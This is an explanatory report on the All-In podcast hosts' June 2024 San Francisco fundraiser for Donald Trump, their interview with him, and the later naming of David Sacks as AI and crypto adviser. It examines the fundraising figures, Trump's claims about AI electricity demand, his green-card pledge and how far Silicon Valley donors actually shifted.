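# The All-In Podcast's June 2024 Trump Interview and Silicon Valley's Turn to Trump

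## The podcast's hosts and the San Francisco fundraiser of 6 June 2024

All-In is a weekly American podcast on technology, markets and politics. Four friends from the technology business have hosted it since 2020: the investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Sacks, and the entrepreneur David Friedberg. On 6 June 2024 Sacks and Palihapitiya held a fundraiser for Donald Trump, then the presumptive Republican nominee for president, at Sacks's home in San Francisco. People on Trump's side said the event raised $12 million. On 20 June the podcast released all four hosts' interview with Trump. In December, a month after winning the election, Trump named Sacks the White House's "AI and crypto czar", an advisory role.

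The dates alone do not show whether the dinner bought the office. It also matters what the hosts wanted from Washington before the dinner, who arranged it, and what Trump promised there.

### Four hosts and their politics

By mid-2024 All-In had about 420,000 Spotify followers, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *David Sacks Tried the 2024 Alternatives. Now He's All In on Trump* (2024), a profile published the day before the dinner. Calacanis and Friedberg did not co-host the fundraiser. Calacanis was known for investing early in start-ups, including Uber. Friedberg had founded Climate Corporation, a weather-data and insurance business for farmers, and sold it to Monsanto in 2013.

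Sacks had the longest political record of the four. At Stanford in the early 1990s he worked on a libertarian student newspaper founded by Peter Thiel, and the two later wrote a book attacking campus multiculturalism. He became chief operating officer of PayPal, the payments company that Thiel and Elon Musk co-founded, and then started Yammer, a workplace messaging service that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies and makes its money when they list on the stock market or a bigger company buys them.

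Sacks had given to both parties. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, he gave $50,000 to Mitt Romney in 2012 and $33,400 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, a gift he later called a favour to a friend. His wife Jacqueline gave Trump $50,000 that year. Sacks sat out the 2020 election. In 2022 and 2023 he gave almost $2 million to national candidates, most of it to support JD Vance, a former venture capitalist who won a Senate seat in Ohio. The couple also gave to two Democrats, Kyrsten Sinema and Ro Khanna, after each had taken a stand that conservatives liked. Trump was at least the fourth candidate Sacks helped in the 2024 presidential race. He had earlier backed Ron DeSantis, Trump's main Republican rival, and co-hosted fundraisers for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Vivek Ramaswamy.

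Palihapitiya, an early executive at AOL and Facebook, had given $250,000 towards Biden's 2020 campaign, according to a CNBC figure repeated in The Western Journal's *San Francisco Tech Mogul Goes All-In for Trump* (2024). He had also recently become chief executive of Hustle, a text-messaging firm whose customers included the committee that works to elect Democrats to the House, as the conservative site The Post Millennial noted in *David Sacks to hold massive fundraiser for Trump in Silicon Valley*.

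Sacks and Palihapitiya had both condemned Trump after his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Mediaite's *Unearthed Video Shows All In Podcast Hosts Savaging Trump* quotes at length from the episode released two days later. Sacks said that Trump was "clearly" responsible and had disqualified himself from national office, but doubted that a prosecutor could win a case, since Trump had not explicitly told the crowd to enter the building. Palihapitiya swore as he called Trump a "scumbag", and wanted him to serve the combined jail time of everyone arrested. Calacanis and Friedberg also criticized Trump harshly.

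Sacks later deleted at least 20 posts from that period, most of them about the riot. Kaczynski asked him about them for *In deleted tweets, Trump's incoming AI and crypto czar*, a CNN report from just before the 2025 inauguration. Sacks replied that he had believed false news reports, had since learned the truth, and now thought the riot was a "psyop" meant to make Trump look bad. CNN pointed out that the "psyop" claim was false. His explanation is also a late account of why he changed sides, because he gave it after he had been chosen for a White House job.

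The Atlantic's *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026), a hostile profile, dates the turn much earlier. In its account, when Facebook and Twitter banned Trump within days of the riot, Sacks stopped describing him as a threat to democracy and began attacking the platforms for censorship. If that is right, his quarrel with the platforms began more than two years before Biden's AI policy. Even so, he held a fundraiser for DeSantis later in 2021 and supported alternatives to Trump until none of them had a chance.

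### The complaints against Biden

The investors who moved towards Trump in 2024 had similar grievances, usually with crypto near the top. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had sued a string of crypto companies. The industry complained that nobody had first set clear rules on which digital tokens counted as securities. A week before the dinner, Biden vetoed a resolution that he said would have "inappropriately" constrained the SEC. Trevor Traina, a San Francisco technology executive who had been Trump's ambassador to Austria, told Reuters that the veto might have been "the final domino" (Ulmer, 2024, *Trump rakes in $12 million at tech fundraiser in liberal San Francisco*). The White House responded that it supported innovation in digital assets and wanted to protect consumers. It had some reason to worry about consumers, since several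 large crypto firms had collapsed in 2022 and the founder of one of them, FTX, had since been found guilty of stealing from customers.

Mergers mattered because selling a start-up to a large company is one of the two usual ways a venture fund makes money, and Biden's antitrust officials were trying to block such sales. This was a weaker reason to prefer Trump than it looked. Tim Wu, a law professor who worked on competition policy in Biden's White House, reminded The Atlantic that the first Trump administration had brought the first of the big cases against Facebook and Google.

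Inflation and taxes also mattered. Many in the industry blamed Biden for inflation, which had led the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates from near zero to above 5%. Higher rates made investors much less willing to wait years for a start-up to turn a profit. Axios' *Scoop*, published in May 2024, observed that Trump had cut taxes in office, while Biden had not raised them on the rich but kept saying he wanted to.

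The complaint about AI centred on an executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests, and it directed federal agencies to develop standards and guidance. Companies did not need a licence or other permission under the order to release a model, but investors feared what might come next. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the largest in venture capital, has said that Biden's officials told him and his partner Ben Horowitz at a meeting in May 2024 that a few heavily regulated companies would make up the whole AI industry, with no room for start-ups. Former officials denied this to The Atlantic. They said that those present had at most predicted where such an expensive technology was heading, and one added that Andreessen "needed a conversion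 story". There is no public transcript of the meeting. Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July, and Fortune (2024) listed their three main reasons as taxes, AI and crypto.

A couple of hours before his guests arrived, Sacks endorsed Trump in a 1,300-word post on X. His stated reasons were the economy, foreign policy, the border, and what he called "lawfare", meaning the use of prosecutions against a political opponent. They did not include AI or crypto. A New York jury had convicted Trump of 34 felonies the week before. According to Fox News, Sacks wrote that voters had now tried four years of each man, which "in tech, we call … an A/B test", and that Trump had done better on all four issues.

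Sacks's emphasis was different on television the next evening, when he was asked what Silicon Valley's Trump supporters hoped to gain. He said that the Biden administration had been "extremely hostile" to crypto and was "already trying to overregulate AI", according to Fox News' *David Sacks*. In the same answer, he denied that the support was "transactional" or involved any "overt quid pro quo". He therefore had AI in mind as an industry concern in the week of the dinner, but it is less clear whether it motivated him personally. Foreign policy is a more likely motive, since his most prominent political position was opposition to American military aid for Ukraine, which he had argued so steadily that Bloomberg Businessweek called it "almost exhausting".

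Palihapitiya described himself as apolitical and did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. Friedberg said only that people in technology would naturally take more interest in politics once federal officials took more interest in them.

### How Vance arranged it

The dinner originated with Vance. He had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms in San Francisco in 2016 and still had friends in the business. By May 2024 he had spent six months urging its richest members to back Trump. He was also a contender to become Trump's running mate, so every large donation he brought in helped his own case too. Axios reported that a fundraiser he organised in Cincinnati that month had a target of $2 million and raised $4.5 million.

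Vance introduced Sacks to Donald Trump Jr. at the Conrad hotel in Washington on 6 March 2024, the day Nikki Haley, Donald Trump's last serious rival for the nomination, left the race. The meeting seems to have been improvised. The New York Times reported, in an article The Star reprinted as *Trump finds friends in Silicon Valley* (2024), that Vance left a conservative gala to join a group dining with Trump Jr. and decided on a whim to invite a friend. Sources told Fox News that Sacks made clear that night that he would support Trump. At the fundraiser three months later, Sacks told his guests that the event began with a call from Vance asking whether he would host.

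In May, the hosts were already hoping that Trump would come on the show. Sacks told Axios that Biden had also been offered a fundraiser, which Axios described as "ostensibly tied to a podcast appearance". Palihapitiya confirmed that All-In had invited Biden on the show and heard nothing back. The hosts also raised the possibility of recording an episode with Trump at the fundraising dinner, though by 5 June Sacks thought a recording later in the year was more likely. These accounts are the best evidence from before the event that the hosts connected the fundraising with the interview. The offer to Biden, if it was serious, is also evidence against the idea that they had designed the pairing for Trump alone.

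None of this is evidence of a promised job. Sacks told Bloomberg Businessweek that he did not want to run for office and that the life of a political appointee, such as an ambassador, sounded like "a lot of glad-handing". He might well have said this even if he wanted an appointment.

### The money

Tickets to the fundraiser started at $50,000. A $300,000 ticket included extras, such as a photograph with Trump, and a couple could pay $500,000 together. Hisle and Zhou (2024) reported in *Trump Raises $33.5 Million, Mostly in Blue-State California* that an invitation also offered admission to anyone who raised $100,000 from others. The evening began with a reception, followed by a smaller dinner for about two dozen technology and crypto executives and investors.

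Guest counts vary. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* put the number at about 80, Sacks said about 100, and a Trump adviser said more than 100. Everyone agreed that the event had sold out.

The $12 million figure came from Harmeet Dhillon, California's Republican national committeewoman, who posted it from the fundraiser. A second, unnamed source gave it to Reuters, and a senior campaign official gave it to Hisle and Zhou. Sacks repeated it on Fox Business, adding that the target had been $5 million. Every identified source was working for Trump's election, and no outsider tallied the donations.

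The number is at least possible. If two dozen people paid $300,000 each for the dinner, they would have contributed $7.2 million, and another 56 to 76 guests at $50,000 each would bring the total to between $10 million and $11 million. Couples' discounts and free places for politicians would lower the total, while a few donors giving well above the ticket price would raise it.

Federal filings help only a little. Large gifts of this kind went to the Trump 47 Committee, which took in $118,539,054 between April and June 2024, according to the filing listed in ProPublica's *Trump 47 Committee, Inc. JUL QUARTERLY Filings* (2024). The San Francisco event would account for about a tenth of that. But campaigns itemise donors in these reports, not dinners, so there is no line to check the $12 million against. What the filing does contain is gifts from people known to have attended. CNBC (2024) found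 $300,000 in the XRP token from Stuart Alderoty, chief legal officer of the crypto company Ripple, and $50,000 in a dollar-pegged token from Ryan Selkis, who ran the crypto research firm Messari. Those are exactly the prices of two of the tickets. (Selkis had been to a Trump fundraiser in Florida as well, so his may belong there.)

American law lets one person give a presidential candidate only a few thousand dollars, but a $300,000 ticket can be legal if the money goes to a joint fundraising committee, which divides one large cheque among several recipients, each with its own limit. According to Bitcoin News, the Trump 47 Committee collected for Trump's campaign, a political action committee that was paying his legal bills, the Republican National Committee and 42 state Republican parties.

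| Recipient | Most that one person could give | How the limit is made up |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's campaign | $6,600 | $3,300 each for the primary and the general election |
| Save America, the committee paying legal bills | $5,000 | One annual gift |
| Republican National Committee | $413,000 | $41,300, plus $123,900 for each of three special accounts |
| 42 state parties | $420,000 | $10,000 each |
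| Total | $844,600 | |

A $300,000 ticket is therefore well within the legal limits. After the campaign and Save America have received their maximum contributions, $288,400 remains, and the national party alone could lawfully accept all of it.

On 20 June, Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss, twin brothers who founded the crypto exchange Gemini and had both attended the dinner, each announced a gift of $1 million in bitcoin. The 15.57 bitcoin that each sent to the Trump 47 Committee exceeded the contribution limit, and the committee returned the excess, which Bitcoin News put at $155,400 apiece. Nobody established whether it did so in bitcoin or in dollars. When Axios published *Tracking Trump's campaign wallets* (2024), an analyst following the campaign's digital wallets had found no trace of a refund, which would fit a payment in dollars.

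That refund is relevant to the $12 million total. It equals $1 million minus the full limit, so if the figure is exact, neither twin had already used part of the limit on a ticket. They may have come as guests. Or the total announced that night may have included pledges that donors had not yet paid, which is fairly common at fundraisers, and "raised" would then overstate the amount collected.

Even if the sum claimed for the event is accurate, it was modest compared with Trump's other fundraising. His campaign and the Republican Party reported raising nearly $53 million in the 24 hours after the New York verdict.

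### What Trump said, and what the table said to Trump

Reporters were not in the room, so accounts of the event come from guests, nearly all of them supporters. Trump spoke for about an hour. He "said he would be the crypto president", Traina told Reuters. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the data company Palantir who had recently given about $1 million to Trump's campaign, understood him to mean that Biden's "crusade against crypto" would stop within an hour of a new Trump term. Dhillon said that Trump gave no specifics on crypto policy. Many in the audience had a lot at stake in that policy, including the twins, Alderoty and executives from the exchange Coinbase.

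AI came up more lightly, with Dhillon posting that Trump was "cracking jokes about AI". Trump complained of being a victim of deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, and a young AI executive responded with a detailed explanation of encrypted keys. In Heath's *Silicon Valley warms up to Donald Trump*, Selkis described what sounds like the same exchange. Someone suggested using a blockchain, the shared ledger on which cryptocurrencies run, to give genuine recordings a digital signature. Trump liked the idea and joked that it was better than the one he had heard from Musk. According to Selkis's summary of the speech, Trump said that the administration's red tape was out of control and that anyone who wanted innovation should back him. None of these guests reported a commitment on AI policy, Biden's executive order or anything else. Trump later returned to what he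 had learned at the dinner in his interview with the podcast.

Sacks hoped the fundraiser would encourage other Trump supporters in Silicon Valley to speak up. He believed that many hid their support, which he called "preference falsification", and he said on the podcast the week before that the event might "break the ice" and set off a "preference cascade", with each open supporter making it easier for the next. The day after the event, he told Fox News that the cascade had begun. Helberg agreed that things had changed. He said that Thiel was the only Trump supporter he had known in Silicon Valley in 2016, and that he now knew dozens. Both men were describing their own circle. According to the Los Angeles Times, federal data released that May showed that people in communications and electronics had given $18.1 million to Biden and his allied groups, compared with $1.4 million to Trump's.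 Sacks's theory is convenient for him and hard to test, because donation figures don't capture hidden supporters.

The clearest case of the hosts pressing Trump for something that evening concerned his choice of running mate, not technology policy. At the dinner, Trump sat between Sacks and Palihapitiya and asked the table whom he should choose. Doug Burgum, the governor of North Dakota and a contender himself, was among the guests. Sacks, Palihapitiya and others all told Trump to pick Vance, according to two people with knowledge of the exchange who spoke to The New York Times for *How a Network of Tech Billionaires Helped J.D. Vance Leap Into Power*. The article was published that July, in the week Trump chose Vance. The Atlantic goes further, saying Vance's attendance "helped close the deal", but the reported exchange is not enough to support that claim. Trump was asking guests at a dinner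 Vance had helped to organise, in the house of a man who had given heavily to Vance's Senate race, so he is unlikely to have been surprised by the answer.

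## The interview of 20 June 2024

Trump recorded the interview with all four hosts on Wednesday 19 June, thirteen days after the dinner, and the podcast posted it the next day. He talked to them for about 50 minutes, and after he left they discussed his answers for another half hour. Trump mentioned the fundraiser's setting on air, saying "I love David's house," a remark that opens *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (Mathews, 2024). Listeners could therefore learn from the episode itself that one of the hosts had recently entertained him.

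The timestamps in the official show notes, All-In's *In conversation with President Trump* (2024), give the running order.

| Subject | Starts at | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: regulation, taxes, tariffs, inflation, the dollar | 1:37 | 10 min 25 s |
| Federal debt, spending cuts, energy, nuclear power | 12:02 | 8 min 20 s |
| Ukraine and Russia | 20:22 | 4 min 45 s |
| Israel and the Palestinians | 25:05 | 3 min 10 s |
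| Abortion | 28:13 | 2 min 55 s |
| China | 31:09 | 1 min 25 s |
| Covid, its origins and the "deep state" | 32:33 | 7 min 5 s |
| The border, immigration and H-1B visas | 39:39 | 6 min 30 s |
| Files on the Kennedy assassination | 46:07 | 2 min |
| Prediction for the debate with Biden | 48:06 | 2 min 10 s |
| The hosts' debrief | 50:15 | 30 min |

The interview spent more time on the Kennedy files than on China. Neither AI nor crypto has an entry, although crypto had been the main topic at the dinner.

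### One minute on AI

Trump brought up AI himself, 17 and a half minutes in, while answering a question about where he would cut federal spending, and he talked about it for about a minute. He said he had learned from talking to "geniuses" at Sacks's house that AI needs double or triple the electricity the country has now. No host asked him about AI during the interview, so he never had to say what he would do about Biden's executive order or about the technology's risks.

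The figure is far too high if it refers to the whole country's electricity. Americans used 4,195 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), according to official data in TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026), and doubling that would require as much again. The most careful estimate of what data centres will need comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which counted expected shipments of computing equipment and modelled how much power each device and its cooling would draw. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of American electricity, with a range of 521 to 843. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of what the country used in 2025, and it covers all data centres, not only those running AI.

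Other forecasters differ on the size of the increase, but none comes near a doubling. EPRI (2026), the electric power industry's research institute, expects data centres to take between 9% and 17% of the country's electricity by 2030, depending on how many planned projects get built. The consulting firm ICF expects total American consumption to rise 39% by 2035, according to Howland's *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (2026). The International Energy Agency forecasts even slower growth, about 2% a year to 2030, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). At that rate consumption would take 35 years to double.

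The highest of the recent forecasts comes from the research firm BloombergNEF. Its model, which starts from chip sales, projects that US data centres will draw 207 gigawatts by 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). If they drew that much every hour of the year, they would use about 1,800 terawatt-hours, or 43% of the 2025 total. That would be a very large amount of new demand, but less than half of Trump's lower figure.

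The claim holds up well if it is limited to data centres' own consumption. They now use roughly 4.5% of American electricity (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*), or about 190 terawatt-hours, and Berkeley's central estimate for 2030 is more than three times that. Someone at the dinner may have told Trump that the industry's consumption would double or triple, and he may have remembered it as the nation's, but there is no record of the conversation to confirm this. He was also right that demand would rise, and forecasters have kept revising their numbers upwards. BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast for 2035 was 83% higher than its forecast from the previous December (TechSpot, 2026, *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*).

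Trump had said much more about AI in an interview posted a week earlier, on 13 June, with Logan Paul, a wrestler and YouTube star whose podcast rarely covers politics. He called AI a "superpower" and "alarming", according to TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War*. He worried that a fabricated video of an American president announcing a missile launch could provoke a real strike before anyone could show that it was fake. He said he had asked Musk whether a foreign leader would have any way to tell, and that Musk had said no. Spectrum News 13 (2024) reported that he also told Paul that someone had used AI to rewrite one of his speeches, and predicted the end of speechwriting as a profession.

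Trump had also already made the electricity argument to Paul. He said that AI consumes enormous amounts of energy, that America had to "take the lead over China", and that environmental objections could hold it back. He credited "super geniuses" in San Francisco with helping him understand the technology, and added that they had given him $12 million. This makes his All-In remark about the clever people at Sacks's house more believable as an account of where he got the idea, since Sacks was not there to be flattered when Trump spoke to Paul.

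Trump was still repeating the number in a July 2025 speech on AI, when he recalled his disbelief on hearing that the industry needed "double what we produce right now for everything", according to the transcript in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*. A year later he said "more than double", in remarks transcribed by Senate Democrats (2026). If he learned anything lasting about AI at the dinner, it was that the industry needed a great deal of power, though the number he remembered was wrong.

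### Oil, wind and the price of a reactor

Trump used the electricity remark on All-In to support his long-standing argument for oil and against wind. He offered energy as part of his answer on the national debt, then nearly $35 trillion. The United States produced 13.7 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, when the world price averaged $69 a barrel, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). At that price, the whole year's output was worth about $345 billion, or 1% of the debt at the time of the interview.

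Oil is also a poor answer to a shortage of electricity, because American power stations burn very little of it. Natural gas generates 40% of the country's power, nuclear 18% and wind 11%. Oil falls within an "other" category that makes up 1%. Trump would have had a stronger case for gas. His objection to wind has some force, because data centres need power around the clock and a grid that relies on turbines needs storage or other plants for when the wind drops. But wind already supplies roughly as much electricity as the whole increase in data-centre demand that Berkeley expects by 2030.

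The most technical exchange of the interview was about nuclear power. A host told Trump that China could build a nuclear plant for $2,500 per kilowatt of capacity, while the United States paid $10,000. At those prices, a large reactor with a capacity of about a million kilowatts would cost $2.5 billion in China and $10 billion in the United States.

The gap matters more for nuclear power than for gas because uranium is cheap and most of the cost of nuclear electricity is the cost of building the plant. A reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt of capacity. If investors need an 8% annual return, each kilowatt of capacity has to earn them $800 a year at the American price, which adds about 10 cents to every kilowatt-hour before fuel and staff. At the Chinese price, the return adds 2.5 cents. Meeting Trump's lower figure, a doubling of the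 national supply, would take about 530 such reactors and cost $5.3 trillion at American prices.

Trump answered with reactor projects in the South that had run far over budget. Two recent projects there support his point. At Plant Vogtle in Georgia, Georgia Power and its partners had finished the second of two new reactors that April, seven years late. The pair has a capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts and cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. The final cost was nearly $14,000 a kilowatt, so the host's American figure was, if anything, low. In South Carolina, two utilities gave up on a similar pair in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The Chinese figure is in line with published estimates, but those usually leave out interest during construction. The Vogtle total includes it, so a like-for-like comparison would narrow the gap somewhat but not close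 it.

### Tariffs and China

Trump defended tariffs as a source of revenue and a way to pressure other governments. The show notes link to a post by Larry Summers, Bill Clinton's last Treasury secretary, who had warned days earlier that Trump's plans would cause stagflation, a combination of rising prices and a stagnant economy. A tariff is a tax on importers, who pass much of it on to customers. Tariffs also make foreign parts more expensive for American manufacturers, who then produce less. Central banks normally raise interest rates to fight inflation, but doing so would further slow an economy that tariffs had already weakened.

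How much this matters depends on the size of the tariff. Inflation stayed low in Trump's first term, when his tariffs covered a limited share of imports. But in the week before the interview, he had suggested to Republicans in Congress that tariffs might replace the income tax. Individual income tax raised about $2.2 trillion in 2023, and Americans imported about $3.1 trillion of goods. A tariff would have to average about 70% to raise the same sum even if imports didn't fall, and they certainly would. Summers's objection is hard to answer for a tariff that large.

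In the segment on China, the hosts asked only whether war with it was inevitable, and Trump said it was not. Neither he nor the hosts mentioned computer chips or export controls. The omission is striking for a technology podcast, because the Biden administration had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and those rules were the main American policy on Chinese AI.

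### A green card with every diploma

The only firm commitment the hosts got was on immigration. Technology companies hire many foreign engineers on the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that an employer must sponsor. The government issues 85,000 new ones a year to companies, mostly by lottery. A green card gives permanent residence and the freedom to change jobs, but Congress caps the number available through employment at about 140,000 a year, including workers' families, and limits each country's share, so Indian engineers can wait decades for one.

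Ibssa and Kim report in *Trump proposes giving green cards to all noncitizen college graduates* that Sacks asked whether Trump would expand H-1B visas for technology workers once he had fixed the border, and Trump said yes. Calacanis then asked him to promise more ability to "import the best and brightest". Trump promised and went much further, saying that anyone who graduated from an American college should get "automatically as part of your diploma a green card". He included people with doctorates and graduates of two-year junior colleges. He described graduates who had wanted to start a company in America but had to go home to India or China, where they became billionaires.

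This broke sharply with his record. In 2017 he had ordered his cabinet to propose ways of reserving business visas for the best-paid or most skilled applicants, and he had called the H-1B programme "very bad", according to ABC News' *Trump proposes green cards for foreign grads of US colleges*. On the podcast he blamed the pandemic for his failure to do more for graduates in his first term, but the pandemic reached America three years into that term and cannot explain the 2017 order.

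On the podcast, Trump had proposed that every graduate automatically receive a green card, but his campaign began to retreat within hours of the broadcast, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Campaign Walks Back Green Card Comments* (2024). Karoline Leavitt, the campaign's press secretary, said there would be "aggressive vetting". It would exclude, as Deseret News (2024) also reported, "all communists, radical Islamists, Hamas supporters, America haters and public charges" (people likely to depend on public benefits). Officials would then choose a few of the "most skilled graduates" who would never undercut American wages.

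A president could not have put either version into effect alone, because only Congress can raise the caps. Chronicle.lu, a Luxembourg news site, noted that Trump had not made clear whether he meant only students on visas or also people in the country illegally. Biden's campaign called the pledge an "empty promise". The immigrant-rights group America's Voice said the pledge contradicted Trump's plans for mass deportations and for restricting legal immigration.

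Most news coverage of the episode was about this pledge. The hosts had therefore drawn real news from Trump, on a subject in which their industry had an obvious interest and three of the four, as immigrants, had a personal one. The pledge stood in its original form for less than a day.

### The debrief

After Trump left, the hosts disagreed about how he had done. Sacks and Palihapitiya praised him. Friedberg had doubts about his answers on the debt and tariffs, the two subjects where the numbers were weakest. Calacanis still had reservations about Trump and brought up 6 January, which nobody had asked Trump about. All four hosts had condemned Trump over the riot at the time, so they were unusually well placed to ask.

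The debrief also included a wish that Trump would surround himself with experts on subjects such as nuclear power and AI. Anyone who had just heard him say that AI needed two or three times the nation's electricity could have wished the same thing, although in hindsight it sounds like a bid for a job, because six months later he gave one of the four hosts a job advising on AI.

The show notes list Sacks's endorsement of Trump and the Winklevoss twins' announcements of their bitcoin donations among the posts "referenced in the show". The hosts did not hide the connection between the programme and the campaign's money. The twins posted their announcements the day after Trump's recording, so the hosts probably taped at least part of the debrief that day or later.

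### How hard the hosts pressed

Critics of Trump's 2024 podcast appearances argue that the hosts went easy on him. *Impaulsive*, Salvati's study of the Logan Paul interview, cites the media researcher Maxwell Modell, who wrote that podcasters prefer a friendly chat to aggressive questioning and that "softball" questions can make a host an accomplice in a politician's self-presentation. Neither Salvati nor Modell was writing specifically about All-In, but the criticism seems more serious there because two of the hosts had just held a fundraiser for Trump.

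The choice of subjects does not really support it, since a campaign aide writing the questions would probably have left out abortion, debt and tariffs. Abortion was among the worst issues for Republicans that year, and the hosts asked Trump where he stood on a national ban. They spent more than eight minutes on debt and spending, and Trump had added nearly $8 trillion to the debt in his first term. They also raised tariffs, another weak point, on which a well-known economist had just attacked him.

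The charge is more convincing when applied to what the hosts did not ask or challenge. They did not ask about 6 January, and the show notes have no segment on Trump's felony convictions, then three weeks old. None of them questioned the electricity figure, although all four worked in technology and at least one had come with detailed costs for nuclear plants.

This can be explained without the fundraiser. By Salvati's account, Paul and his co-host, who had not held a dinner for Trump, were deferential throughout and laughed along with his complaints. Podcasters depend on guests who want to come back, and a former president is a very good guest. All-In differs in that Sacks and Palihapitiya openly wanted Trump to win, which gave them a reason to go easy on him even without the fundraiser.

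## From the interview to Sacks's appointment, June to December 2024

A week after the podcast released the interview, Biden performed so poorly in a televised debate with Trump that some Democrats asked him to leave the race. Abram Brown argued in The Information that some press coverage had exaggerated Silicon Valley's shift towards Trump before the debate, but that the shift would "now surely begin in earnest". Brown expected most converts to keep quiet about it, but in July several of the industry's best-known investors publicly declared their support for Trump.

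### Endorsements and a running mate

On 8 July the Republican National Committee adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, as Defense One (2024) reported. The platform called the order "dangerous" and offered in its place a vague commitment to "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It was more specific on crypto, promising to end the "crackdown" on the industry and defend people's right to mine bitcoin and hold their own digital assets.

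The San Francisco dinner cannot explain the AI promise, because Trump had already made it six months earlier, before Sacks supported him. According to The Washington Times (2024), Trump made the promise at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 and added that he would ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

On 13 July a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Musk endorsed him that evening and praised his toughness, comparing him to Theodore Roosevelt. News outlets then reported that Musk had pledged $45 million a month to America PAC, a new group working to turn out Trump's voters. Musk denied the reports (Fortune, 2024). By the end of the campaign he had spent more than $250 million, well above the $180 million that four months of the reported pledge would have totalled.

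Trump chose Vance as his running mate on 15 July, and Sacks spoke at the Republican convention in Milwaukee the same day. Sacks blamed Democrats for crime and homelessness in San Francisco and accused Biden of provoking Russia's invasion of Ukraine with talk of expanding NATO. He had made these arguments for years, and they had little to do with the job he later got.

Technology investors welcomed Vance because they expected him to remove rules on AI and crypto. But they also objected to Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's challenges to mergers. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) pointed out that Vance had praised her work.

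Andreessen and Horowitz explained their endorsement on their own podcast on 16 July. Horowitz said that Trump was the right choice for "little tech", meaning start-ups. Andreessen called the government's treatment of crypto a "brutal assault" and acknowledged that their firm was one of the largest crypto investors in the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why some Silicon Valley investors are backing the Trump-Vance campaign* (2024).

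On tax, they objected to Biden's proposed 25% minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, which would have counted gains on assets they had not sold. A founder whose shares rose by $100 million on paper could owe up to $25 million without having received any cash. Andreessen said this would make start-ups "completely implausible" and that "Venture capital just ends." He overstated the danger, because the Treasury's proposal let people whose wealth was mostly in assets they could not easily sell postpone the tax on those assets, in return for an extra charge later. Semafor agreed that venture capital would struggle under such a tax, but thought the tax was unlikely to take effect for that reason.

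Also on 16 July, Sacks posted the names of 17 prominent technology figures who supported Trump, including Musk and Horowitz, with the message "Come on in, the water's warm." This public support was at least the visible part of the "preference cascade" he had predicted before the dinner.

### How many people turned, and how much money

Seventeen people are very few in an industry that employs millions. The best attempt to count ordinary donors who switched to Trump is a Los Angeles Times analysis of eight Silicon Valley cities from that June. About 3% of the people there who had given to a Democratic presidential nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following cycle.

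The analysis could understate or overstate the industry's shift. It used data released in May 2024, so it omits anyone who turned after the dinner, the debate or the shooting. It also left out San Francisco, where Sacks lived, and would not count a disillusioned Democrat who stopped giving as a convert. But many residents of the eight cities it covered do not work in technology, so some of the 3% may have had no connection to the industry.

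The election results support the same conclusion. Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, backed Biden by 72.6% to 25.2% in 2020 and Kamala Harris by 68% to 28% in 2024. Riccardi (2025) reported in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that this swing of about 8 points matched the swing in California as a whole. If engineers had been moving towards Trump for reasons of their own, the county should have shifted further than the rest of the state.

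Employees of the largest tech companies hardly shifted toward Trump. According to OpenSecrets figures in Bonik Barta's *Workers at several large US tech companies overwhelmingly back Kamala Harris*, employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and their families had given Harris's campaign $2.16 million by September 2024, nearly 40 times what they gave Trump. Microsoft's employees gave her $1.1 million and Amazon's gave $1 million.

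OpenSecrets, a non-partisan organisation that tracks American political money, lists the final totals for the 2023–24 cycle in its table *Interest Groups*. Donors in communications and electronics, the category that includes most technology companies, gave $331 million to candidates and parties. Democrats received 79%, about $262 million, and Republicans 20%, about $66 million. The sector's donors gave another $162 million to outside groups, which OpenSecrets does not divide by party. Even if all of that had gone to groups on the Republican side, Democrats would still have been ahead, by $262 million to $227 million.

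But those figures omit most of the people this report is about. OpenSecrets classes venture capitalists under finance, so it doesn't count gifts from Sacks, Andreessen and Horowitz under technology. It must count Musk's money elsewhere too, because nearly all of his $250 million went to outside groups and the technology sector's total for such groups is only $162 million. Musk alone spent roughly as much as all the sector's donors gave to Democratic candidates and parties. The turn to Trump therefore looks far larger when measured by dollars than by number of people.

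Venture capitalists as a group did not at first follow their most famous members in backing Trump. The Information reported that just before the June debate, the technology site Pirate Wires added up venture capitalists' donations and found that Democrats had received more than four times as much as Republicans. Mike Solana, who runs the site, works at Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund and had no obvious reason to make the Democrats look strong.

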